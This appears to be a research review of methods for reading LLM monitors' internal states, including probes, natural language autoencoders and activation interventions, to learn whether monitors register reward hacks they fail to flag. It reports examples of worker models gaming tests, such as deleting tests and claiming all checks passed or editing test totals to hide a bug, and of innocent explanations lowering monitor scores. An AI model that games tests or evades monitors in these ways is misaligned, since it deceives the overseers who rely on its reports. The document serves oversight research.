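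In one test, an overt act was added to each of 20 hacks that had innocent explanations. The worker deleted the tests and printed a message that all checks had passed. The monitor caught all 20, with an average score of 0.96. When the explanation for the added act stated its real purpose, the monitor also caught all 20, with an average of 0.99. An innocent explanation therefore made almost no difference when the action was blatant.

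The less obvious cases were 25 hacks that GPT-5.4 produced on a single data-merging task, all with innocent explanations. In 21 of them, the worker's commands touched the grader, the program that checks the answer. The monitor caught 20 of those 21, with an average score of 0.90. It gave a score of 0.10 to each of the other four, in which the worker never touched the grader. Changing how accurate the explanations were had little effect. The monitor caught 80% of the 25 hacks when the explanation matched the record and 84% when it contradicted the record.

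These results are evidence against the idea that a reassuring explanation stops the monitor from flagging the worker, whatever the worker does. They do not settle what happened in the probe experiment, which used hacks in which the worker's actions reveal little. The monitor may have given a low score despite detecting the hack, or because it judged from the available evidence that the work was probably legitimate, and its behaviour would be the same in either case.

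The control is also small, since the subtle hacks all come from one task and only four of them avoid the grader. It also used Claude as the monitor, whereas the gap comes from the Qwen models. Shiromani and Richter conclude that researchers should run a control like this before treating a gap as evidence of concealed knowledge, whereas Bowkis and Africa interpret a similar gap as hidden knowledge.

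### Whether the probe does the detecting

A more general objection applies to every probe on a monitor. The monitor computes its activations from the transcript, so they cannot contain more information about the problem than the transcript does. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

Here x is the transcript, h is the activation, and Y is the label (reward hack or clean). The mutual information I(Y; x) measures how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the label, and I(Y; h) measures the same for the activation. If half of the transcripts contain a hack, the initial uncertainty about the label is one bit. If a careful reader could always tell from the transcript whether it contains a hack, then I(Y; x) is one bit, and I(Y; h) can be anything from zero to one bit.

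The model's weights also affect the activation, because they determine how the monitor processes the text and contain general knowledge, such as how programmers hide bugs. But the weights are the same for every transcript, so any difference between two of the monitor's activations comes from a difference between the inputs.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended the argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which studies probes for grammatical properties in the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. In that case, a perfect probe would reveal only something about language, not about BERT.

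So a good enough probe could detect a reward hack that the monitor never recognised. In the rounding-bug case, the monitor's activations might encode that the worker changed an expected total but not the program, without encoding that this hid the bug. A probe trained on many labelled hacks could learn that such edits usually accompany cheating. It would then give the transcript a high score, even though only the probe had linked the edited test to a reward hack.

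The usual reply is that probes measure how easily information can be extracted, not just whether it is there. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gives the example of a picture of a lion. Nobody could spot the lion by looking at the raw bytes of the image file, even though they contain more information than the picture. Similarly, each layer of an image classifier discards some information, yet linear probes identify the object better from the deeper layers. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for ease of extraction by defining information as what an observer can learn from a limited number of examples. Under that definition, processing can add information.

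A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the monitor's activations, so if it finds the hacks, the monitor's layers must have arranged the relevant information in a fairly simple way. That is some evidence that the monitor did part of the work of detecting them, but it is hard to say how much. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is the better goal for probing, but note that it has no agreed definition. An activation also contains thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe has many features to combine, including ones that the monitor does not use for its verdict.

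*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that an internal state counts as representing something only if it carries the information and the model can use that information. A successful probe is evidence only that the state carries the information.

### Controls on what the probe has learned

The most basic check is to shuffle the labels "hack" and "honest" randomly among the transcripts and repeat the whole procedure. The new probe's AUC on test data should be about 0.5, because the labels are now random. A clearly higher figure points to a mistake, such as the same transcript appearing in both the training and the test data. If the researchers pick the best of eight layers after every shuffle, they can also measure how much that choice inflates the AUC. But a probe that relies entirely on a telltale word would still pass, since the word would stop predicting the labels after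 the shuffle.

Control tasks test how much a probe can learn without help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose method Pimentel and colleagues describe, gave every word a random label that had nothing to do with grammar. A probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined selectivity as follows:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

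A probe on a monitor might correctly classify 90% of transcripts as hack or honest, but only 60% when the labels depend on an arbitrary feature, such as the name of the first file the worker opened. Its selectivity would be 30 percentage points. If its accuracy on the arbitrary labels were 88%, its success on the real ones would be weak evidence about the monitor. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes the purpose of this comparison as separating information encoded in the model from memorisation by the probe.

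Pimentel and colleagues object that favouring high selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, even though memorising is a legitimate part of learning a language. They prefer to compare the activations with a simpler representation of the same input. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with word representations that ignored the rest of the sentence. BERT provided at most 12% more information about grammatical relations between words, and it did better on parts of speech in only five of the languages. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops a related approach, measuring the usable information that a representation adds to a baseline.

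The natural baseline for a probe on a monitor is a classifier trained on the words of the transcript, with the same labels and the same training and test split. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success can be explained by what a simple classifier can learn from the text. Li and colleagues made this comparison in the study that also tested a jury on security analyses. They gave DeepSeek-14B its own earlier analyses of 200 pieces of code and averaged its activations over up to 256 tokens of each. They then trained probes to detect whether the analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. Classifiers that used only which words were present did about as well, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero for all three labels.

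The probes also had no greater advantage over the text classifiers on DeepSeek-14B's own analyses than on analyses by a different model, DeepSeek-70B. The probes were therefore detecting what the text contained, and there is no sign that they detected the reasoning that produced it.

Li and colleagues assigned the labels with rules that looked for particular words and phrases, which made this study unusually favorable to text classifiers. Whether a transcript contains a reward hack depends on more than its vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to monitors. Belenky and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they trained a small text-only model on Terminal Wrench itself, with about 14 million parameters and no access to any monitor's activations. On 442 transcripts from tasks outside its training data, the model reached an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a GPT-5.4 judge.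 At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 91% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%.

Training on labelled examples can thus be enough to beat a capable monitor's verdict. Belenky and colleagues had the explanations in 30 correctly detected hacks reworded in neutral language, and the text-only model still caught 23 of the hacks. Models without access to a monitor's activations can therefore also withstand a change of wording, which weakens the inference from the 0.86 that Shiromani and Richter obtained with probes trained on unaltered hacks. A version of the text-only model trained on transcripts without the worker's explanations reached 0.76, about the same as the 0.78 that Shiromani and Richter's probe reached on actions alone, although the two studies used different selections of hacks.

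The two studies are not equivalent, however, because the judge that Belenky and colleagues beat was already very accurate, while the verdicts in the probe experiment were close to guessing. Length is the only text-based baseline that Shiromani and Richter report for their probes. A text classifier trained and tested on their 250 transcripts would show how much of the 0.94 and 0.98 requires the monitor's activations.

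### Removing the evidence from the text

Another way to test a probe is to delete the passages that state the problem openly. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for probes that look for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias in the model being probed. Removing text such as stated reasoning or system prompts that reveal the behaviour lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, almost the same as guessing, compared with 0.89.

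A sandbagging model may have a relevant internal state that it never expresses, but a monitor has to get its evidence about the worker from the transcript. A drop in AUC when that evidence is removed is therefore not a fault in itself. However, the probe may respond to open admissions, such as a worker saying it will bypass the check, and fail on hacks where the monitor would have to infer the problem. Shiromani and Richter's 8B probe had an AUC of 0.999 on unaltered hacks, while a probe trained the same way had an AUC of 0.86 when the explanations looked innocent. Evidence stated in the explanations probably accounted for much of the near-perfect result.

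### Transfer and matched transcripts

If a probe has learned only the peculiarities of its training data, it should do badly on a new kind of problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, most of them conversations, labelled by whether the model's final reply contained a statement it had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents that secretly carried out a harmful task alongside the one the user had requested. After each action, they added a follow-up question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that received only the agent's actions.

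This kind of transfer makes it less likely that a probe relies on a few words or on the style of one dataset. The data-processing objection still applies, because a probe could learn textual signs of lying that appear in both conversations and agent transcripts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a probe on transcripts whose text gave no help in telling lies from honest denials. Two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them did have it. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had an identical structure. A probe on the models' activations still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. The difference had to come from the models' weights, so activations can reveal something about a model that its transcript does not.

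The probes in these tests examined the model that was acting or lying, and the one that separated the denials was a small transformer, not a linear probe. The result does not apply directly to the usual monitor experiment, in which the same monitor reads different transcripts. A comparable experiment would give the same transcripts to two monitors, only one of which had learned to recognise a particular hack. If a probe responded to the hack only in the trained monitor's activations, differences in the text could not explain the result.

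### Changing the direction that the probe found

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can test whether the model uses that direction by removing it while the model runs. Li and colleagues did this with their probe for whether an analysis identified a vulnerability. At one layer, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction with its average value:

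h′ = h − (u·h)u + mu

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of u·h over the transcripts used to fit the probe. The new activation h′ matches h in every direction perpendicular to u, but its component along u no longer varies with the text.

The intervention changed DeepSeek-14B's conclusion about the code in 15 of 59 cases. As a control, removing random directions changed the conclusion in 5 to 11 cases. The intervention also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that originally had one. The p-values, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, were 0.051 for the changed conclusions and 0.034 for the removed statements. Only 36 of the 59 output pairs had a readable conclusion both before and after the intervention, so the count may have missed changes in the other 23.

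The direction therefore influenced the model's answers only modestly more than a random direction did. Li and colleagues do not claim that it selectively controls whether the model identifies a vulnerability. DeepSeek-14B was also analyzing code in this experiment, not reviewing another model's work, so the result does not show whether a monitor's verdict depends on the information a probe finds.

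## Translating the monitor's activations into words

A linear probe scores an activation on one question that researchers chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short English text without researchers specifying what to look for. In the rounding-bug case, researchers could read a description of the monitor's activation at a token after the edit to the test file. The description might mention a changed total, or even a worker hiding a bug. How much to trust the description depends on how the NLA was trained.

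### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally be and writes a description of roughly 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

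Training reduces the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two. A second formula turns this error into a quality score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

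An FVE of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the NLA does no better than always guessing the average activation, h̄. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the error L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. To give it a better starting point, the researchers showed snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" when it predicts the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to rebuild the activations from the lists. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

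The rest of the verbalizer's training used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer described new activations and earned a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output was to the original activation. It had no example descriptions to copy at this stage. The reconstructor continued to train at the same time, with the original activations as the correct answers.

### Why the description can be false

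The error L depends only on the two activations, so a description full of false statements, or one that no person can read, still earns the full reward if the reconstructor can recover the original activation from it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even though the FVE increased. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the style it established keep the descriptions readable. But the warm-start texts are themselves Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

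*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when those guesses are bad. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as one that started from plausible statements, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the two FVE scores as 0.68 and 0.70. Even for the NLA with the plausible start, a language-model judge rated only 7.6% of claims as plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Unlike the FVE scores, these percentages depend on a judge whose accuracy is unknown.

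Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the term "confabulations" for false statements in the descriptions. They found confabulations at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, where the NLA's description included the false statement that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

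To see when confabulation happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

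All of these checks concern claims about the input. If a description of the monitor's activation mentions a test with a changed total, anyone can look for that test in the transcript. But there is nothing to compare with a claim that the monitor suspects cheating, which is the kind of claim needed to distinguish a failure to report the problem from a failure to detect it.

The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not encode, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an activation might encode only that the total changed and the program did not. The verbalizer could infer from this that the worker was hiding a bug and include that in its description. The verbalizer, rather than the monitor, would then have detected the problem, which can also happen with a probe.

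### Reading monitors while they judge

Bowkis and Africa applied NLAs to three monitors (Qwen-7B, Gemma-12B and Gemma-27B) that were judging transcripts from stronger workers. They took the transcripts from three labelled datasets, TRACE, MALT and Terminal Wrench. They used three versions of Terminal Wrench: the original, a sanitised version without the incriminating statements in the worker's reasoning, and a stripped version with only the commands and their outputs. The problem cases included sabotage, hard-coded solutions and other kinds of reward hack.

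The monitor's stated answer was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the worker had reward-hacked. It can take any value between 0 and 1, so it avoided the coarse scoring that puts many monitors at a disadvantage against probes.

Bowkis and Africa took descriptions from eight evenly spaced positions along the transcript and from the token where the monitor answers yes or no to a follow-up question about reward hacking. They tried eight wordings of that question.

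A separate reader then had to classify each transcript from the descriptions alone. One reader was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model that received instructions but no training for the task. The other was a logistic regression, the same type of classifier as a linear probe, trained on labelled examples of the descriptions. Its inputs were word counts weighted by rarity, a scheme known as TF-IDF. In the basic version, a word's weight is

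weight = count × ln(N/n)

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in all of 1,000 descriptions gets a weight of zero, and a word that occurs in ten of them gets about 4.6 per occurrence.

The table gives the results for the trained reader, compared with the monitor's stated answer.

| Transcripts | Descriptions from eight positions | Descriptions from the follow-up answer |
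|---|---|---|
| MALT | Better | Better |
| TRACE | No better | Better |
| Terminal Wrench, original | No better | No better |
| Terminal Wrench, sanitised | No better | Better |
| Terminal Wrench, stripped | No better | Better |

Bowkis and Africa are not fully consistent about the last two rows. In one passage, they describe the follow-up descriptions as only comparable to the stated answer on Terminal Wrench. Elsewhere, they write that the trained reader significantly outperformed the stated answer on every dataset except the original Terminal Wrench transcripts, and they make the same exception in the caption to their comparison. The table follows the second account, which distinguishes between the three versions of Terminal Wrench. The first may describe Terminal Wrench as a whole, with the gains on two versions diluted by the third.

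On this reading, the descriptions helped in the two versions where the worker's own words revealed less, but not where its reasoning was intact.

The small untrained reader scored at or near chance on every dataset when given the descriptions from the eight positions. Bowkis and Africa then tried untrained readers of four sizes, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 100 hacks and 100 clean transcripts from MALT. The larger readers did better, so the smallest one's poor scores were partly due to its limited ability to use the descriptions.

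### Why ordinary tokens mostly describe local text

The descriptions from the eight positions were of little use to a reader. On one Terminal Wrench task, a description from a run with a hack was about documentation for a command-line tool, one from an honest run was about numbered tests and error messages, and neither mentioned cheating.

A model's activation at a given token helps it predict what comes next, which in the middle of a log depends mostly on the log's format. The warm start probably strengthens this focus on format, because its instructions asked Claude to list the features that matter most for predicting the next words and required the last item to describe the very end of the text.

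Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that relevant content can be confined to a few tokens. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token of the reported answer. In another test, the model wrote in its response that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion.

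A monitor's recognition of the edited test could be just as localised, in which case eight readings would probably miss it. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, would require generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bowkis and Africa tried using the monitor's attention to choose positions, but this worked no better than spacing them evenly.

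Asking the follow-up question removes the need to search, because the monitor has to combine its evidence at the token where it answers. With the trained reader, descriptions from that token did better on TRACE and Terminal Wrench than descriptions from the eight positions, and about as well on MALT.

However, a follow-up question can also lead the monitor to notice something it missed the first time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer an NLA when investigating whether a model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they suspect it is less able to draw new inferences. That advantage is lost if the activation comes from the monitor's answer to a follow-up question.

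The comparison with the stated answer is still reasonable, because the monitor gives that answer in response to the same kind of question. It can show whether the monitor's activation and answer differ at that moment, but not what the monitor had registered earlier.

### What the trained reader contributes

The word-count classifier needs only words that occur more often in descriptions of one group than of the other, so it works even if the descriptions are false or never mention cheating. If the hacks in a dataset came mainly from tasks about web servers, for example, the word "server" would help the classifier, even though it reveals nothing about how the monitor judged the worker's conduct.

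The need for labels also removes much of the appeal of a tool meant to produce readable output. Bowkis and Africa call this awkward. Larger untrained readers do better on MALT, which shows that some of the signal is accessible without labels, but larger readers are also better at guessing from the subject matter which transcripts are likely to contain a hack.

The channels that Bowkis and Africa compare do not include a word-count classifier trained on the transcripts themselves. If such a classifier did as well as the one trained on descriptions, using the monitor's activations would have added nothing to detection.

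### The monitor's written reasoning as a rival source

Bowkis and Africa also trained a probe on the monitor's activation at the follow-up answer, and a reader on the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. The probe did best overall, usually followed by the chain of thought, then the NLA descriptions, then the stated answer. The chain of thought led most clearly on the original Terminal Wrench transcripts. On some of the sanitised or stripped transcripts, the descriptions made up most of the difference between the stated answer and the probe.

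The probe unsurprisingly beat the NLA. It works directly on the activation and detects only one thing, whereas the NLA's description leaves out some of the information in the activation.

The comparison between chain of thought and descriptions is the fairest of these because both went through a trained reader, unlike the stated answer. The reader of the chain of thought recovered more missed hacks. The reasoning also often showed that the monitor was aware of the hack. It is easier to interpret than a probe score and takes far fewer resources than an NLA. However, the monitor may work the problem out as it writes its reasoning, and so find a hack that it would not have registered if it had answered at once.

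The NLA reader caught some hacks that the chain-of-thought reader missed. But when Bowkis and Africa pooled the errors, the chain-of-thought reader corrected more of the NLA reader's mistakes than the other way round. Any two imperfect classifiers will differ on some cases, so the value of adding the NLA reader depends on how many false alarms come with the extra hacks it catches. Bowkis and Africa suggest sending a transcript to the other reader when the first has low confidence in its verdict. They expect NLAs to matter more if future models don't write down their reasoning, or learn to leave certain thoughts out.

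### Choosing between rival accounts

Two papers from October 2026 question how useful the descriptions are. Denamganaï notes that in training, a description only has to let the reconstructor rebuild one activation, and never has to rule out a false account of it. An overseer does need to rule out false accounts. In the rounding-bug case, the overseer would have to choose between two accounts of the same activation, "the monitor takes the edit as a way of hiding the bug" and "the monitor takes the edit as a correction to an outdated test". Denamganaï predicts that descriptions will reveal which activation they belong to but won't help anyone choose between such accounts.

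The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from ordinary conversations with a chatbot. The reconstructor stood in for the human overseer. It turned each candidate account c into an activation, and its score was the similarity to the real one:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The NLA's own description counted as the true account. It won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from different conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the true account, for example from trademark law to copyright law. Against these altered versions, the true account won only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47% to 73%.

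Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore responded more to wording than to truth. Rewording by an outside model typically added error equal to only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, so a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor does not explain this result.

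Denamganaï argues that this setup favors the NLA, since the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and its score uses the real activation, which no human overseer could read. The experiment also assumes that the NLA's description is true, which biases the result in the other direction because descriptions contain confabulations. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to score it above another false claim, which would push the result towards 50%.

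The result comes from one NLA and a small sample. Every rival differed in a claim about the conversation, so the result does not show how well descriptions separate rival claims about a model's own processing. It also does not contradict the finding that a description carries a good deal of information about its activation, although Denamganaï cites work by Anurin suggesting that this information is largely a summary of the preceding text. The scores in Bowkis and Africa's experiment are also unaffected, because a trained reader can sort transcripts even if none of the descriptions is true.

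Denamganaï adds that reading activations can help only with questions the transcript doesn't settle, such as how the monitor interpreted a change to the test. A careful reader can tell from the transcript whether the worker changed the test, so an NLA has no advantage on that question over someone with the full text.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical argument and report no experiments of their own. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does in the model. In their example, a state fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the state, in which case the statement about softening bad news could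 be missing or false without lowering the score.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score cannot show that an explanation is faithful. In their view, an explanation is faithful only if the role it gives to a state is the role that state really plays in producing the output, whereas the score measures only how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original. They accept that words characterising a state can affect the reconstruction, but point out that such words improve the score if they bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not they are accurate. They also note that the deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered only claims about the input, so claims about a state's role have not been tested even in that way.

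They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated reconstruction as proof and backed up each case study with another method. But they object that such support is hardest to find where people most want it. Researchers can check an account of how a model plans a rhyme, but they have no record of what a deployed model believes about being tested, or of what a monitor registered when it missed a problem.

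On this view, NLAs therefore remain useful as a source of hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld want reports to separate identifying statements from characterising ones, give the known rate of confabulation, and mark untested statements about a state's role as hypotheses. Someone should test such a statement against the model's behaviour before an audit relies on it.

Šekrst and Geld propose a test adapted from a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. In the rounding-bug case, researchers would change "hiding the bug" to "correcting an outdated test" in the description and rebuild an activation from each version. They would then add the difference to the monitor's own activation and check whether the monitor's score changes from 0.2. If the two rebuilt activations were the same, the reconstruction score would not support the original wording. If the monitor's score did change, the state would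 have some causal connection to the verdict, but Šekrst and Geld caution that the monitor might just be responding to the added content as it would to a new line in its prompt.

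## Whether the internal signal affects the verdict

A probe or an NLA can extract information from an activation even if that information has no effect on the monitor's verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) therefore distinguishes three claims. The paper draws this distinction for LLM judges, which grade or compare other models' answers, but it applies equally to monitors.

| Claim | In the rounding-bug case | Evidence it needs |
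|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe can tell from the monitor's activations that the transcript contains a reward hack | The probe's accuracy on new transcripts |
| Causal influence | Changing those activations changes the score of 0.2 | An intervention while the monitor runs |
| Causal use | The monitor drew on that information when it arrived at 0.2 | Evidence about the activations in that particular run |

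A probe–verdict gap, such as the one Shiromani and Richter measured, is evidence only that the signal can be decoded from the model's activations, not that it affects the verdict. Either can be true without the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the activations that represented the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count.

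### Patching, steering and ablation

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the rounding-bug case, researchers could write a second version of the transcript in which the worker admits that it changed the test to hide the bug. Suppose the monitor scores this version 0.9. The researchers then run the original transcript, replace the activation at the last token in layer 20 with the one from the second version, and run the remaining layers. If the score rises from 0.2 to about 0.9, the copied activation holds enough information to determine the score.

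Patching replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it does not identify which information made the difference. Patching the activation after the last layer also trivially changes the verdict, because the monitor computes its next token from that activation alone. The useful finding is therefore how early in the network a patch starts to change the verdict.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation:

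h′ = h + αu

Here u is a direction of length 1, such as the one from a reward-hack probe, and α sets the steering strength. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the reading along u is u·h = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 gives h′ = (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4.6. If the monitor's score for the rounding-bug transcript rises as α increases, its later layers respond to that direction. However, a large α can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the monitor's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works.

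Ablation removes the direction. Li and colleagues replaced the reading along it with its average, but the simplest version sets the reading to zero:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the same example, h′ = (1.44, −1.08). If the ablation lowered the rounding-bug score from 0.2 to 0.05, the information along u was probably contributing to the 0.2. Ablation comes closer than steering to testing whether the model used the information, because it removes something that was present in the original run.

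If ablation changes nothing, the monitor may still have used the information, since other directions can carry it too. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the altered activations. If ablation changes the score, the cause may be general damage, so they also need to remove something random for comparison. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction that a truth probe had found changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements, while removing 16 random features of the activations changed it on 0.7%. In the ablation by Li and colleagues, however, removing random directions had a substantial effect.

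### Judges whose verdicts are worse than their activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 open-weight evaluators on 14 datasets. Their main result comes from 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judge chooses the better answer, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the human label. The median judge reached 0.89 on an easy part of the benchmark. The table gives the averages for the adversarial part.

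| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, answers in one order | 0.483 |
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The verdicts were slightly worse than guessing. Averaging over both orders cancels a judge's preference for the first or second position. Accuracy fell because this position preference had partly hidden a preference for longer answers.

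The probe was only a little more accurate than the rule of choosing the shorter answer, so it might have succeeded mainly by detecting length. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to subtract whatever these features could predict, then trained the probe on the remainder. Its accuracy fell to 0.686, still well above the 0.507 it reached with shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe's accuracy was 0.684 and the verdicts' accuracy was 0.482.

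Surface features therefore explain much, but not all, of the probe's success. The rest could still come from aspects of the wording that the nine features do not cover. As with probes on monitors, the probe may have learned from its labels to use information that the judge itself does not associate with quality.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, built an unsupervised probe, which needs no human labels for training. They gave a model two texts followed by a sentence stating that Choice 1 was better, then repeated this with Choice 2. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's cancels most of what the two prompts have in common. The probe is the direction in which these differences vary most across many such pairs.

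Across six datasets and four model families, these probes agreed with human judgements more closely than the models' prompted verdicts did, except on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A probe on a small model almost always did better than the prompted verdict of a much larger model from the same family.

The direction has to stand out in the activations without labels, so labels cannot explain this result. It is therefore better evidence that the models themselves compute something related to quality. However, the added sentence prompts the model to compare the two texts, much as a follow-up question would. Maiya and colleagues also did not test whether the direction affects the verdict.

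### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of their 50 judges. To find out where a verdict can first be changed, they ran each question twice, with the answers in opposite orders. At each of ten depths in the network, they copied the activation from one run into the other, at the token where the judge gives its verdict. The causal decision depth is the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict for more than half of the pairs. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 23 in a model with 40 layers.

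The study compared the depth at which patching works with the depth at which the verdict becomes readable. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives the verdict the judge would reach if it skipped the remaining layers. This early verdict first matched the actual one at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching worked at an earlier layer than the logit lens.

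Later layers can apparently use information before the lens can decode it, so if a simple reading tool finds nothing in a monitor's middle layers, that is only weak evidence that the monitor registered nothing there.

Both depths concern the verdict the judge gave, right or wrong, and neither shows where the correct preference is. Judges whose verdicts could be changed earlier did not gain more from a probe (correlation 0.06). The estimates are rough, since each judge was tested on only 8 to 12 pairs.

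The interventions also showed that part of the position bias runs through a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations for length bias, and removing it changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Steering along such bias directions flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases.

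However, removing the length direction did not bring the judges into closer agreement with people. If the judges had identified the better answer but a preference for length had overridden that choice, removing the preference should have made them more accurate. The result counts against this hypothesis, although another bias could have taken its place. Similarly, if a monitor gives a low score after reading an innocent explanation, removing the explanation's effect would reveal a suppressed detection only if the monitor had detected a problem.

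Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a common shortcut, direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes directly to the output without switching it off. Its ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking from actual interventions. The shortcut does not count indirect effects, and about 82% of the biased effect passed through other components before reaching the output.

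### Predicting when a probe will help

The gain from probes varied by benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram predict this gain with a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human label from answer length alone. A score of 0.5 means that length does not help predict the label. The probe in this comparison is smaller than the one that reached 0.846 and uses only the provisional verdicts that the logit lens gives at each layer.

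| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.840 | 0.220 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.758 | 0.275 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.868 | 0.178 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.739 | 0.113 |
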